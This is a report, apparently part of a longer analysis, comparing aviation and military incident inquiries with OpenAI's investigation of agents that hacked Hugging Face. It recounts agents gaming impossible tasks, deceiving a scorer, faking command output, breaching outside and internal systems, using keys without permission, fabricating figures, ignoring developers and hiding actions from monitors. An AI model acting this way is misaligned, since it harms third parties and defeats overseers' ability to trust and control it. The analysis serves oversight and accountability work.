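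The managers had a conflict of interest, though they may not have noticed it. A similar piece of foam had come off another shuttle in October 2002, and they had approved the next launch anyway. Evidence that foam had seriously damaged *Columbia* would have shown that their earlier reasoning was poor.

According to the board, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, whereas NASA would normally have required proof that it was safe. They could not do that without the pictures. The board recommended a technical authority, independent of the programme, that would make binding decisions on exceptions to technical requirements. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for costs or schedules. The board also recommended making it standard to photograph every shuttle in orbit, so that nobody would have to request images.

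Pictures might not have saved the crew, although NASA judged in a study for the board that a rescue by the shuttle *Atlantis* would have been challenging but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early in the flight.

The board had to establish its own independence too. NASA's administrator activated it on the day of the accident, and NASA revised the board's charter after members of Congress objected to the agency's influence over it. The board had no power to give NASA orders, but it could publish what managers had written to one another so that readers could judge their reasoning for themselves.

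### Separate military inquiries

The US military deals with the conflict between learning and punishment by holding two inquiries. After a serious crash, the Air Force convenes a safety investigation board, whose only purpose is to prevent another accident. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use the confidential statements to discipline anyone. A separate accident investigation board gathers evidence for lawsuits, disciplinary action and the public. The safety board hands over physical evidence and other factual material, but the second board has to interview the witnesses again.

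The courts have supported this arrangement. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act did not require the Air Force to release confidential statements made to its safety investigators. The case began when an airman was injured while ejecting from his plane and sued the companies responsible for the equipment. This confidentiality may keep useful evidence from people who are injured.

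A senior commander convenes both boards, so neither is independent of the military. Keeping the boards separate protects a mechanic who admits a mistake much better than it protects the public from a commander who would prefer a narrow inquiry. Having two groups study the same crash also costs more.

An AI company could copy the main idea without copying the whole system. One group would investigate why agents escaped and could not pass on what employees told it in confidence. A second group would gather its own evidence if the company had to decide whether an employee broke a rule. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns already separates misconduct from safety concerns, but it doesn't promise that investigators will keep a witness's account of a safety incident out of a disciplinary case. Unlike the Air Force, a company also can't stop a court from ordering it to hand over those accounts, unless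 legal privilege protects them.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport in the United States. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s because an agency that regulates and promotes transport may share the blame for an accident. The NTSB doesn't need an airline's consent to open an investigation, and it can compel companies to produce evidence.

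The NTSB still depends on companies for expertise. Under its *party system*, it invites the airline, the manufacturer and others to contribute technical staff, but not lawyers. These parties help collect facts and can propose conclusions, while the NTSB does the analysis and decides the probable cause. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study of this system, warned that the parties have an interest in the outcome because lawsuits usually follow a major accident.

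The NTSB can punish a party to an investigation that breaks its rules. In June 2024 it found that Boeing had given journalists non-public information about the investigation of a panel that blew off a 737 in flight. Boeing remained a party, but the NTSB stopped sharing information from the inquiry with it.

The NTSB usually publishes interviews, so witnesses get less confidentiality than in a military safety investigation. Federal law still bars people from using NTSB reports as evidence in a suit for damages, though they can use much of the underlying factual material. The NTSB makes recommendations but cannot ground an aircraft or order a repair. The FAA has the power to act on those recommendations. After the 737 accident, for example, the FAA grounded the affected planes while the NTSB investigated. This division avoids making one body responsible for both stopping work and explaining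 why it went wrong.

### Blameless postmortems and accountability

Software companies have adopted the protection of witnesses but not the use of independent investigators. In a *blameless postmortem*, colleagues reconstruct an incident on the assumption that the people involved acted sensibly, given what they knew. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, explained the reasoning in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). Engineers who expect punishment leave out details, so managers learn less about how the work really happens, and another failure becomes more likely.

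One objection to blameless reviews is that they leave nobody accountable. A company can blame every failure on "the system" and never ask who designed it or refused to pay for a better one. Blamelessness also protects people unequally. An engineer who types the wrong command may need that protection, but an executive who rejected a safeguard had more information, time and power over the result.

The usual reply is that accountability doesn't require punishment. Employees can owe their colleagues a full account of what they did, and managers can owe them a fix by a set date, without anyone losing a job. Most versions of this approach still allow punishment for recklessness. *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), by the psychologist James Reason, recommends a substitution test. It asks whether a colleague with similar training would have behaved the same way in the same circumstances,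 in which case replacing the person will not fix much.

Amy Edmondson offers some evidence that companies blame people for failures too often. In *Strategies for Learning from Failure* (2011), she describes asking executives what share of their organisations' failures were truly blameworthy. They usually answered 2% to 5%, but said their organisations treated 70% to 90% as blameworthy. These are off-the-cuff estimates, and the executives may have been generous in judging failures that included their own.

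The substitution test would be useful at OpenAI. If most trained responders would have let the hacking test continue on 27 June, the company needs to change the instructions it gives them. The substitution test works less well for decisions about how much monitoring to run or how fast to release a model, because few people make those decisions and others in the same post would face the same commercial pressure. Reviewers of such decisions have to decide whether the pressure was justified, and the executives who created it are badly placed to judge that.

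A blameless account should still explain why people acted as they did. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* criticises the company's technical report for leaving out essentially all of the employees' reasoning. OpenAI could have explained the advice of 27 June, for example, without naming anyone.

### Who did what at OpenAI

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach combined a chain of command with several kinds of review. Responders contained the problem and reconstructed what the agents had done. Teams from across the company joined them and, according to OpenAI, reported regularly to executive leadership. Management could therefore act quickly, and on 25 July, five days after linking its agents to the breach, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the hacking.

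Outside lawyers also took part, and OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of the experts retained to assist them. OpenAI asked its outside advisers to validate key findings and suggest improvements. CrowdStrike is more independent than OpenAI's own staff, but an expert working for a company's lawyers has less freedom than a public investigator. Some of its work may also be legally privileged. OpenAI has not said whether CrowdStrike wrote a full report.

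Two permanent bodies reviewed the investigation and the planned repairs. The internal Safety Advisory Group assesses what models can do and whether their safeguards are adequate, and makes recommendations to management. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and provides oversight independent of management.

When Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's corporate restructuring in October 2025, her published conditions gave the committee authority to require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. But OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the breach. The conditions mention releases specifically, so it is less clear whether the committee could have stopped an internal test.

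This arrangement leaves part of the conflict of interest in place. Executive leaders received the investigation's regular reports, and two employees had reportedly warned top executives months earlier about weak monitoring during tests. An inquiry into how OpenAI handled that warning would need to report to the board committee without going through those executives. OpenAI has not published such an inquiry.

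OpenAI's planned changes deal more directly with the power to stop work. It is building tools to halt tests across the company by workload type, agent type or evaluation task, and a system to end a test automatically if on-call staff don't respond. Its new procedure will also specify who decides when to isolate systems and notify affected parties. Responders could then stop a test first and leave the causes of the incident to a slower review.

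### The METR and Redwood review

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed outside review of an AI incident so far. It describes what the three reviewers found during six days at OpenAI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Neither organisation accepted payment for the review.

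OpenAI agreed to the review on 29 July and at first offered two days on its premises. It later invited the investigators back twice. They received about 1.2 million message board entries and about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' private reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which OpenAI had also closed off to its own researchers.

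The extra visits changed the results. OpenAI had picked the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Until then, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' project, but it was an agent, and a later agent with a similar name had coordinated much of the work. In *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times story syndicated in The Indian Express, Cotra says the investigators learned about the agents' complex organisation only on the last day.

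#### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on the main research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and OpenAI's analysis suggests that this mattered. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), but those made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

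The agents soon found how to get the right answer by cheating. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained that way, though OpenAI had not switched on any such check. So they tried to deceive the scorer. According to Wijk and colleagues, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

This differs from OpenAI's explanation that the agents attacked Hugging Face to find or steal solutions. If OpenAI is right, a company could reduce the temptation to attack by keeping the answers off the internet, but agents that already have the answers and want to disguise how they got them would still have a reason to attack.

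The two reports also seem to disagree about the evidence. At least 96 of the transcripts that the outsiders read contained false output, because agents had learned to pretend to run one command while running another. The examples they found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if the monitors use different logs, or if OpenAI was describing other attempts, but neither report settles this.

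The investigators had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, to analyse most of it. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing. In one case it summarised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but could not rule it out. They were more confident in the broad findings than in individual stories they had not checked by hand.

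#### What the review left out

Accounts of the time window differ. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) and Greenblatt's (2026) blog summary of the full report both give 7–13 July. The full report gives 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all its data come from 7 July or later. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI rebuilt the compromised server on 6 July.

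OpenAI chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to the server that day, and the last because the attack on Hugging Face ended then. These dates left out the message board that agents had used in May and the events of 19 July, when agents took control of a cluster of OpenAI's own computers. Some of those agents ran on a different unreleased model and got in with keys and code that earlier agents had left behind.

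The agreement limited the review to seven questions about the agents' behaviour and reasoning. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind, and OpenAI added one about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed. The review did not cover:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
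- how training had produced the behaviour;
- whether OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs were any good.

The investigators therefore could not ask why staff had let the test continue in June. The *Columbia* board spent much of its report on that kind of question.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general account of the scope and terms. For example, it limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to 30, although a private version contained more than 100. The investigators kept the right to state whether they thought OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation, and they reported that it had not. The investigators also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments on the draft.

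#### Criticism of the terms

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the review covered only a small part of the episode, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the takeover of OpenAI's own computers probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company had fixed the problem. His criticism carries weight because Redwood took part in the review. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. A reader commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong asked for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has.

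An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had invited the investigators in and supported publication. The spokesperson called the collaboration an important precedent and said OpenAI would use the experience to improve its support for future investigations. The investigators praised OpenAI for sharing data and answering questions while its own inquiry was still under way, but acknowledged in a footnote that their work depends on good relationships with companies. OpenAI had granted them two extra visits out of goodwill and could have refused both.

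The findings can be right despite the review's narrow scope. The outside reviewers contradicted OpenAI about the agents' motive, which is some evidence that they reached their own conclusions. But their report isn't evidence that OpenAI has fixed its procedures, because the reviewers had no permission to examine them.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

METR has proposed a more regular system, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. AI companies would log incidents of misbehaviour and investigate the most serious in depth. Independent researchers would conduct or at least review those investigations, looking for the cause of the behaviour in a model's training as well as in the incident itself.

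An *embedded evaluator* is an outsider who works inside a company for a longer period, usually before anyone knows of a particular incident. METR and Redwood had already tried this at OpenAI. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a pilot from 21 July to 11 August in which each organisation sent one researcher to study the company's monitoring. The researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from it. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

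In September Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises their tasks:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice.
- METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
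- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training.

This goes further than the company's earlier use of outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments mainly as a way to check claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. The new assessors can examine training data, source code and unfinished versions of models.

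The terms for Apollo, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most detailed. Six people will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. They may explain how any removal affects their conclusions. They can't publish what an employee told them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

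| | Hugging Face review | Monitoring pilot | Apollo's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days | Two people, about three weeks | Six people, four months |
| Access | Data that OpenAI supplied, and interviews | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Agreed models, periods and questions, and staff whom OpenAI selects |
| Publication | Full report, with redactions that the authors could describe | Broad summary, with redactions they could not independently disclose | Two reports that can explain the effect of redactions |

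The monitoring pilot gave its researchers deeper access than the Hugging Face review did, but the public learned less from it because only OpenAI received the 61-page report and everyone else got a summary. Deeper access therefore doesn't make an evaluation useful to outsiders unless they also know what the company left out.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which employees some assessors speak to and, in many cases, approve each member of their teams. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the article's complaint about staff selection is consistent with Apollo's own terms. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

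Some limits on assessors are reasonable, because a visitor with unrestricted access could carry valuable secrets to a competitor, and an assessor with four months can't study everything. The limits also differ between assessors. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that METR will have room to decide what to investigate in one of its two assessments. But a company that chooses whom an assessor interviews can keep the assessor away from the employee who objected to a test, even if it never hides a document.

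Anthropic instead chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator, an arrangement with its own conflict of interest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture may see more than METR did in six days, but it has more to lose from a damaging report. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

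Most of the work planned at OpenAI concerns models and safeguards. An embedded evaluator might notice an incident that staff had dismissed, but would not necessarily have the authority to find out why they dismissed it. Transluce may come closest to that kind of inquiry. According to Infobae, it plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

### Who can open an inquiry the company has not chosen

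The outside reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic described above all needed the companies' agreement. The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to outside auditors, but it is voluntary. Inside OpenAI, the board's Safety and Security Committee is best placed to start an inquiry that management doesn't want, but it would still depend on employees or assessors to tell it that something was wrong.

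Attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission and Congress can open inquiries without a company's permission, and several have. They can demand documents and testimony, which METR could not. But enforcement lawyers look for broken laws, and a company that expects to face them in court has a reason to say as little as possible. No US agency investigates AI incidents the way the NTSB investigates aviation accidents, with technical staff who look for causes and leave punishment to others.

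Members of Congress have proposed two bipartisan bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, that would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models, according to the Indian Express. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants to require companies to report containment failures.

The EU already has some of this power. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts, request access to the model and its source code, and fine a company that refuses. But OpenAI could argue that the act's exemption for pre-release research and testing covers an internal model, like the one that did most of the hacking.

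## Trigger rules AI companies have written, tested on known cases

Few outsiders can open an inquiry that an AI company doesn't want, so the company's own rules largely determine what it examines. A written trigger specifies in advance which facts require action, but its wording determines how much judgement is left. A rule that the engineer on call must stop a closed test whenever an agent reaches the internet leaves little to decide, but if the rule covers only "serious" internet access, the engineer has nearly as much to decide as without a rule.

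### OpenAI's rules for alerts

In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI described a monitoring system that checks models' reasoning and actions for signs of deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims for the system to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for violations of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour.

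Staff who receive a page may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule reverses the burden of proof that the *Columbia* engineers faced.

Up to about an hour could pass between detection and a pause. That is slow for a computer but probably fast enough to help, since the agents took almost 13 hours to go from one compromised Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines.

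OpenAI lists its escalation triggers under "Changes made", but its description shows that it was still developing them. The table separates the rules already in use from those OpenAI had only announced.

| Rule | What sets it off | What follows | Status when announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paging | The most severe alerts | Staff may end the experiment | In use, with coverage still expanding |
| 30-minute rule | Staff can't conclusively show that the alert is false | Expected pause | In use |
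| Automatic stop | Paged staff don't respond | The system ends the test | Planned |
| Escalation triggers | Listed behaviours, such as unauthorised coordination between agents | A response that depends on severity | Planned |
| Training thresholds | Misalignment of a set severity during training | Immediate containment, or a fix during the run or before the next one | Being introduced |
| Disclosure framework | An employee flags a suspected case | Triage onto one of three tracks | In use from 16 September |

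OpenAI already had a more general plan, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which was public by late May 2026. It describes procedures for deciding whether an event is an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams then have to determine the cause, scope and impact. But OpenAI applies the framework's risk procedures mainly to models it has released, and only "in some cases" to internal ones. An internal research model did most of the hacking in July, so it was unclear how far the framework applied.

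### The September framework and its first six cases

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, eleven days after it acknowledged the German wiki incident in a post on X. That post had promised a framework within weeks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. Exposure by outsiders therefore seems to have hastened both the disclosure and the framework.

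Once an employee flags a case, investigators assess what happened, what they still don't know and whether it affected anyone outside the company. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the three tracks:

- A case is ready for disclosure if it needs little further investigation. OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
- A minor investigation is for cases that need more technical review. The target is 12 business days.
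- A larger investigation is for complex cases, which may require OpenAI to notify third parties or review safety more widely. It has no fixed timetable.

Technical staff decide whether to publish, according to ITPro, and employees they overrule can go to senior leadership. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, but Fried and Sabin report that security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. The framework mainly covers disclosure, and flagging a case under it doesn't pause anything.

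OpenAI published six cases with the framework. It said that they were individual instances and did not show how often misalignment occurs.

| What happened | Known date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model told itself to ignore developers' messages, in summaries it wrote to continue its own work | Discovered 9 August |
| During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models left themselves instructions to hide mistakes | Discovered 9 July |
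| A model used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find a county's earnings figures and made them up | Discovered 25 May |
| Models twice uploaded files to public hosting services, to obtain a citation or search for an image | Discovered 25 May |
| Models used a package server to exchange requests and answers between separate training tasks | Seen about 26 May |
| Cooperating agents put a workbook on a public hosting service, despite instructions to use only local files | Happened in April |

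The dates of the first four come from Financial Express. Even the most recent discovery took about 27 business days to reach the public, more than twice the target for a minor investigation. The discoveries of late May took nearly 80. OpenAI's new rule did not exist yet, so these delays did not break it, but OpenAI would have to publish much faster to meet it. Fried and Sabin don't report whether the days count from discovery, from an employee's flag or from the choice of track. If they count from the choice of track, OpenAI could take months to triage a case and still meet its target.

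The package server case appears to be the message board that the leaders of incident response still did not know about in early July.

### Triggers at other companies

Some companies' triggers depend on what a model can do, whether or not it has done anything wrong. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, in its voluntary policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level in hacking if, for example, it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal and no human guidance.

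After the Hugging Face breach, AI safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models might already have crossed this line. OpenAI's technical report partly supports this, describing agents that found unknown vulnerabilities and attacked "hardened production environments" without human direction. But the agents had specific test questions to answer, and they got in partly with passwords and keys that people had left exposed. Whether the models crossed the line therefore depends on what counts as "well-defended" and as a "general goal". Because the required safeguards need only be "specified", OpenAI could also end the halt by writing them down before building them.

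The February 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* both use thresholds as triggers. Google DeepMind prepares a response plan when a model's test results reach an "alert threshold" for a dangerous capability. Meta committed to stop developing a model if its risk reached a critical threshold and Meta could not reduce it. An agent that posts on a stranger's wiki would trigger neither rule unless someone treated the event as evidence of a dangerous capability.

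xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is closer to an incident rule. If xAI learns of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, including loss of control over a model, its possible responses include calling the police, cutting off users and temporarily shutting the system down. xAI also commits to a postmortem afterwards. The word "imminent" excludes a good deal, such as a break-in that ended months before anyone found it.

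In 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the company to prepare for and rehearse certain incidents, including the theft of a model's weights and severe failures of its safeguards against misuse. An agent breaking out of a test is a different kind of event, but Anthropic still halted its cyber evaluations in July 2026, before it had found any incident of its own.

These four documents date from 2025. Companies revise such policies often and may have more detailed internal procedures, so the published texts are a weak guide to what staff do today.

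The Indian Express reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI disclosed incidents months after they happened. Anthropic published its first three break-ins six days after finding them, so most of its delay came before detection. A disclosure deadline that starts at discovery would have done little to shorten that delay.

### The rules applied to four cases

The table shows how OpenAI's rules would have applied to four cases if all the rules, including the planned ones, had been in force at the time. The answers are based on the rules' wording, which OpenAI's staff might interpret differently.

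| Case | Pause required? | Investigation required? | Disclosure required? | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message board, May 2026 | Not for the messages alone; probably for the internet access | Probably, under the planned triggers | Probably | "Critical security boundary"; "cross-agent or cross-run coordination" |
| Alert of 27 June 2026 | Yes, if it was among the most severe | Probably, under the planned triggers | Only if someone flagged it and reviewers agreed | "Most severe"; "false positive" |
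| German wiki edits, 2026 | Unclear | Probably, under the planned triggers | Probably, but without a deadline | "Boundary circumvention"; third parties |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No | Probably, under the older response plan | Possibly | "AI safety incident"; "misalignment" |

In May the agents wrote their messages with credentials that OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a vulnerability. Someone who considered only security boundaries could reasonably have decided that the agents had crossed none. The planned triggers would remove that argument because they list unauthorised coordination between agents as a behaviour in its own right. They would also cover observations by employees, such as a team noticing the board in May, whereas the 30-minute rule applies only after a page.

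The alert of 27 June is harder to classify. It came from a security tool that had detected a *port sweep*, an automated search for open connections on other machines, but OpenAI wrote its paging rule for monitors that read models' reasoning. Even if the rule had covered this alert, a responder could have called it a false positive because the agents were taking a hacking test. Yet the responders knew that the activity was real, so the alert was not false in the ordinary sense. OpenAI could remove this ambiguity by defining a false positive as an alert about activity that stays within the limits of the test.

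A pause that day would have been valuable. The agents already had administrator access to the package server, but the first confirmed case in OpenAI's timeline of them running their own code there is dated 29 June.

The wiki edits fit the planned triggers well, because agents with permission only to read were posting messages to one another. But a ban on posting may not count as a critical security boundary, so the rules might have led to an inquiry without stopping the edits. The edits also affected a third party, which would probably have put them on the slow track. OpenAI therefore has no target date for publishing the cases that matter most to outsiders. Tracing victims and warning them privately can take time, which is a good reason for a longer limit, but OpenAI could set a deadline for the initial notice.

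The sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably not have set off an alert, because OpenAI does not list flattery among the behaviours its monitors look for. The older response plan includes user feedback among its sources, so complaints from users could have led to an inquiry. Gulf News reports that OpenAI defines misalignment broadly, as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints, and excessive flattery arguably qualifies.

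Withdrawing the update may not have ended the harm. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post, argues that GPT-4o remained a major cause of delusions and suicides even after OpenAI restored the earlier version. The post, written angrily in an afternoon, is weak evidence for so serious a claim. But a trigger that depends on a sudden change could miss a harm that existed before the change and continued after it.

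### OpenAI's claim about its present monitoring

OpenAI says its present monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, but this is the company's own assessment, made when it already knew what to look for. The agents had been online for about three days by the time of the breach on 11 July, so a page sent more than a day before the breach could still have come well after the escape.

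The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the test's graders. But a monitor that reads reasoning will do worse if a model learns to write less about its plans. Researchers at METR and Redwood also found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI doesn't report how many false alarms the system would have raised in those weeks, so it is hard to judge whether staff would have taken the page seriously.

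### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to ignore or dismiss real alarms after receiving many false ones. *Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals*, published by the Joint Commission (2013), which accredits American hospitals, cites an estimate that 85% to 99% of alarms need no response from staff. The Commission had received reports of 80 alarm-related deaths over three and a half years, though false alarms did not cause all of them.

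The 30-minute rule forces a pause when staff can't decide whether an alert is false, but it doesn't stop tired staff from dismissing alerts too quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI's monitors send 40 severe alerts a week and staff can show within the time limit that 30 are false. The other ten lead to pauses. If each pause delays a test by four hours, the company loses 40 hours of testing a week, and managers will want fewer pauses. The easiest way to reduce them without changing the written rule is for staff to dismiss alerts that are "probably" false, although the rule requires them to establish this conclusively.

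One answer is to limit how often responders are paged. Google's handbook for running online services recommends that an on-call engineer handle at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because each takes about six hours including follow-up. An AI company that exceeds such a limit can hire more responders or page them for fewer kinds of alert. If it pages them for fewer kinds, it will miss some incidents, but it will have chosen which risks to accept.

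A company can also test its trigger rule by planting alarms whose correct response it already knows. OpenAI plans automated probes that regularly test whether its security controls work, and it could test its responders the same way. If they dismissed a fifth of the planted breaches as false alarms, the company would know the rule was failing without having to learn it from a real breach.

### Gaming and discretion

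People can also describe an event so that it stays just below a threshold. At OpenAI, a manager who wants to avoid a pause could rate an alert as less than severe, and one who wants to postpone publication could call a case complex. General Motors' engineers did something similar with the faulty ignition switch, possibly without intending to deceive.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned in protest, argues that AI companies need to look beyond specific rules to their culture. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees and adds that determined people can game any rule and that "without the spirit of the rules, there is no hope". He considers Anthropic's culture better than OpenAI's but still inadequate. Both men are offering judgements, and neither has measured how often staff evade rules.

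Written triggers can still help despite their argument, because they give an employee who feels uneasy about a test something specific to tell a manager. The employee can say that an alert arrived at 2 a.m., that nobody had shown it to be a false alarm by 2:30, and that the test is still running. Such a rule helps most where the culture is mediocre, because citing it takes less courage than challenging a superior's judgement.

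Words such as "severe" leave OpenAI's staff a great deal of discretion, as does its choice to "expect" a pause instead of requiring one. Some discretion is necessary, because a rigid rule might stop a harmless test at great expense. OpenAI says it wants to work with other developers, researchers and regulators to develop more objective criteria for disclosure. It could make its alert rules more precise sooner by publishing examples of alerts that were and were not severe.

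It could also require staff to write down why they did not treat an alert as severe, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects officials to do when they decide not to inspect an event. Someone outside the team could then check a sample of those decisions. Apollo Research will have access to OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviours they have flagged, according to thezvi, although its task doesn't include checking whether staff classify alerts correctly.
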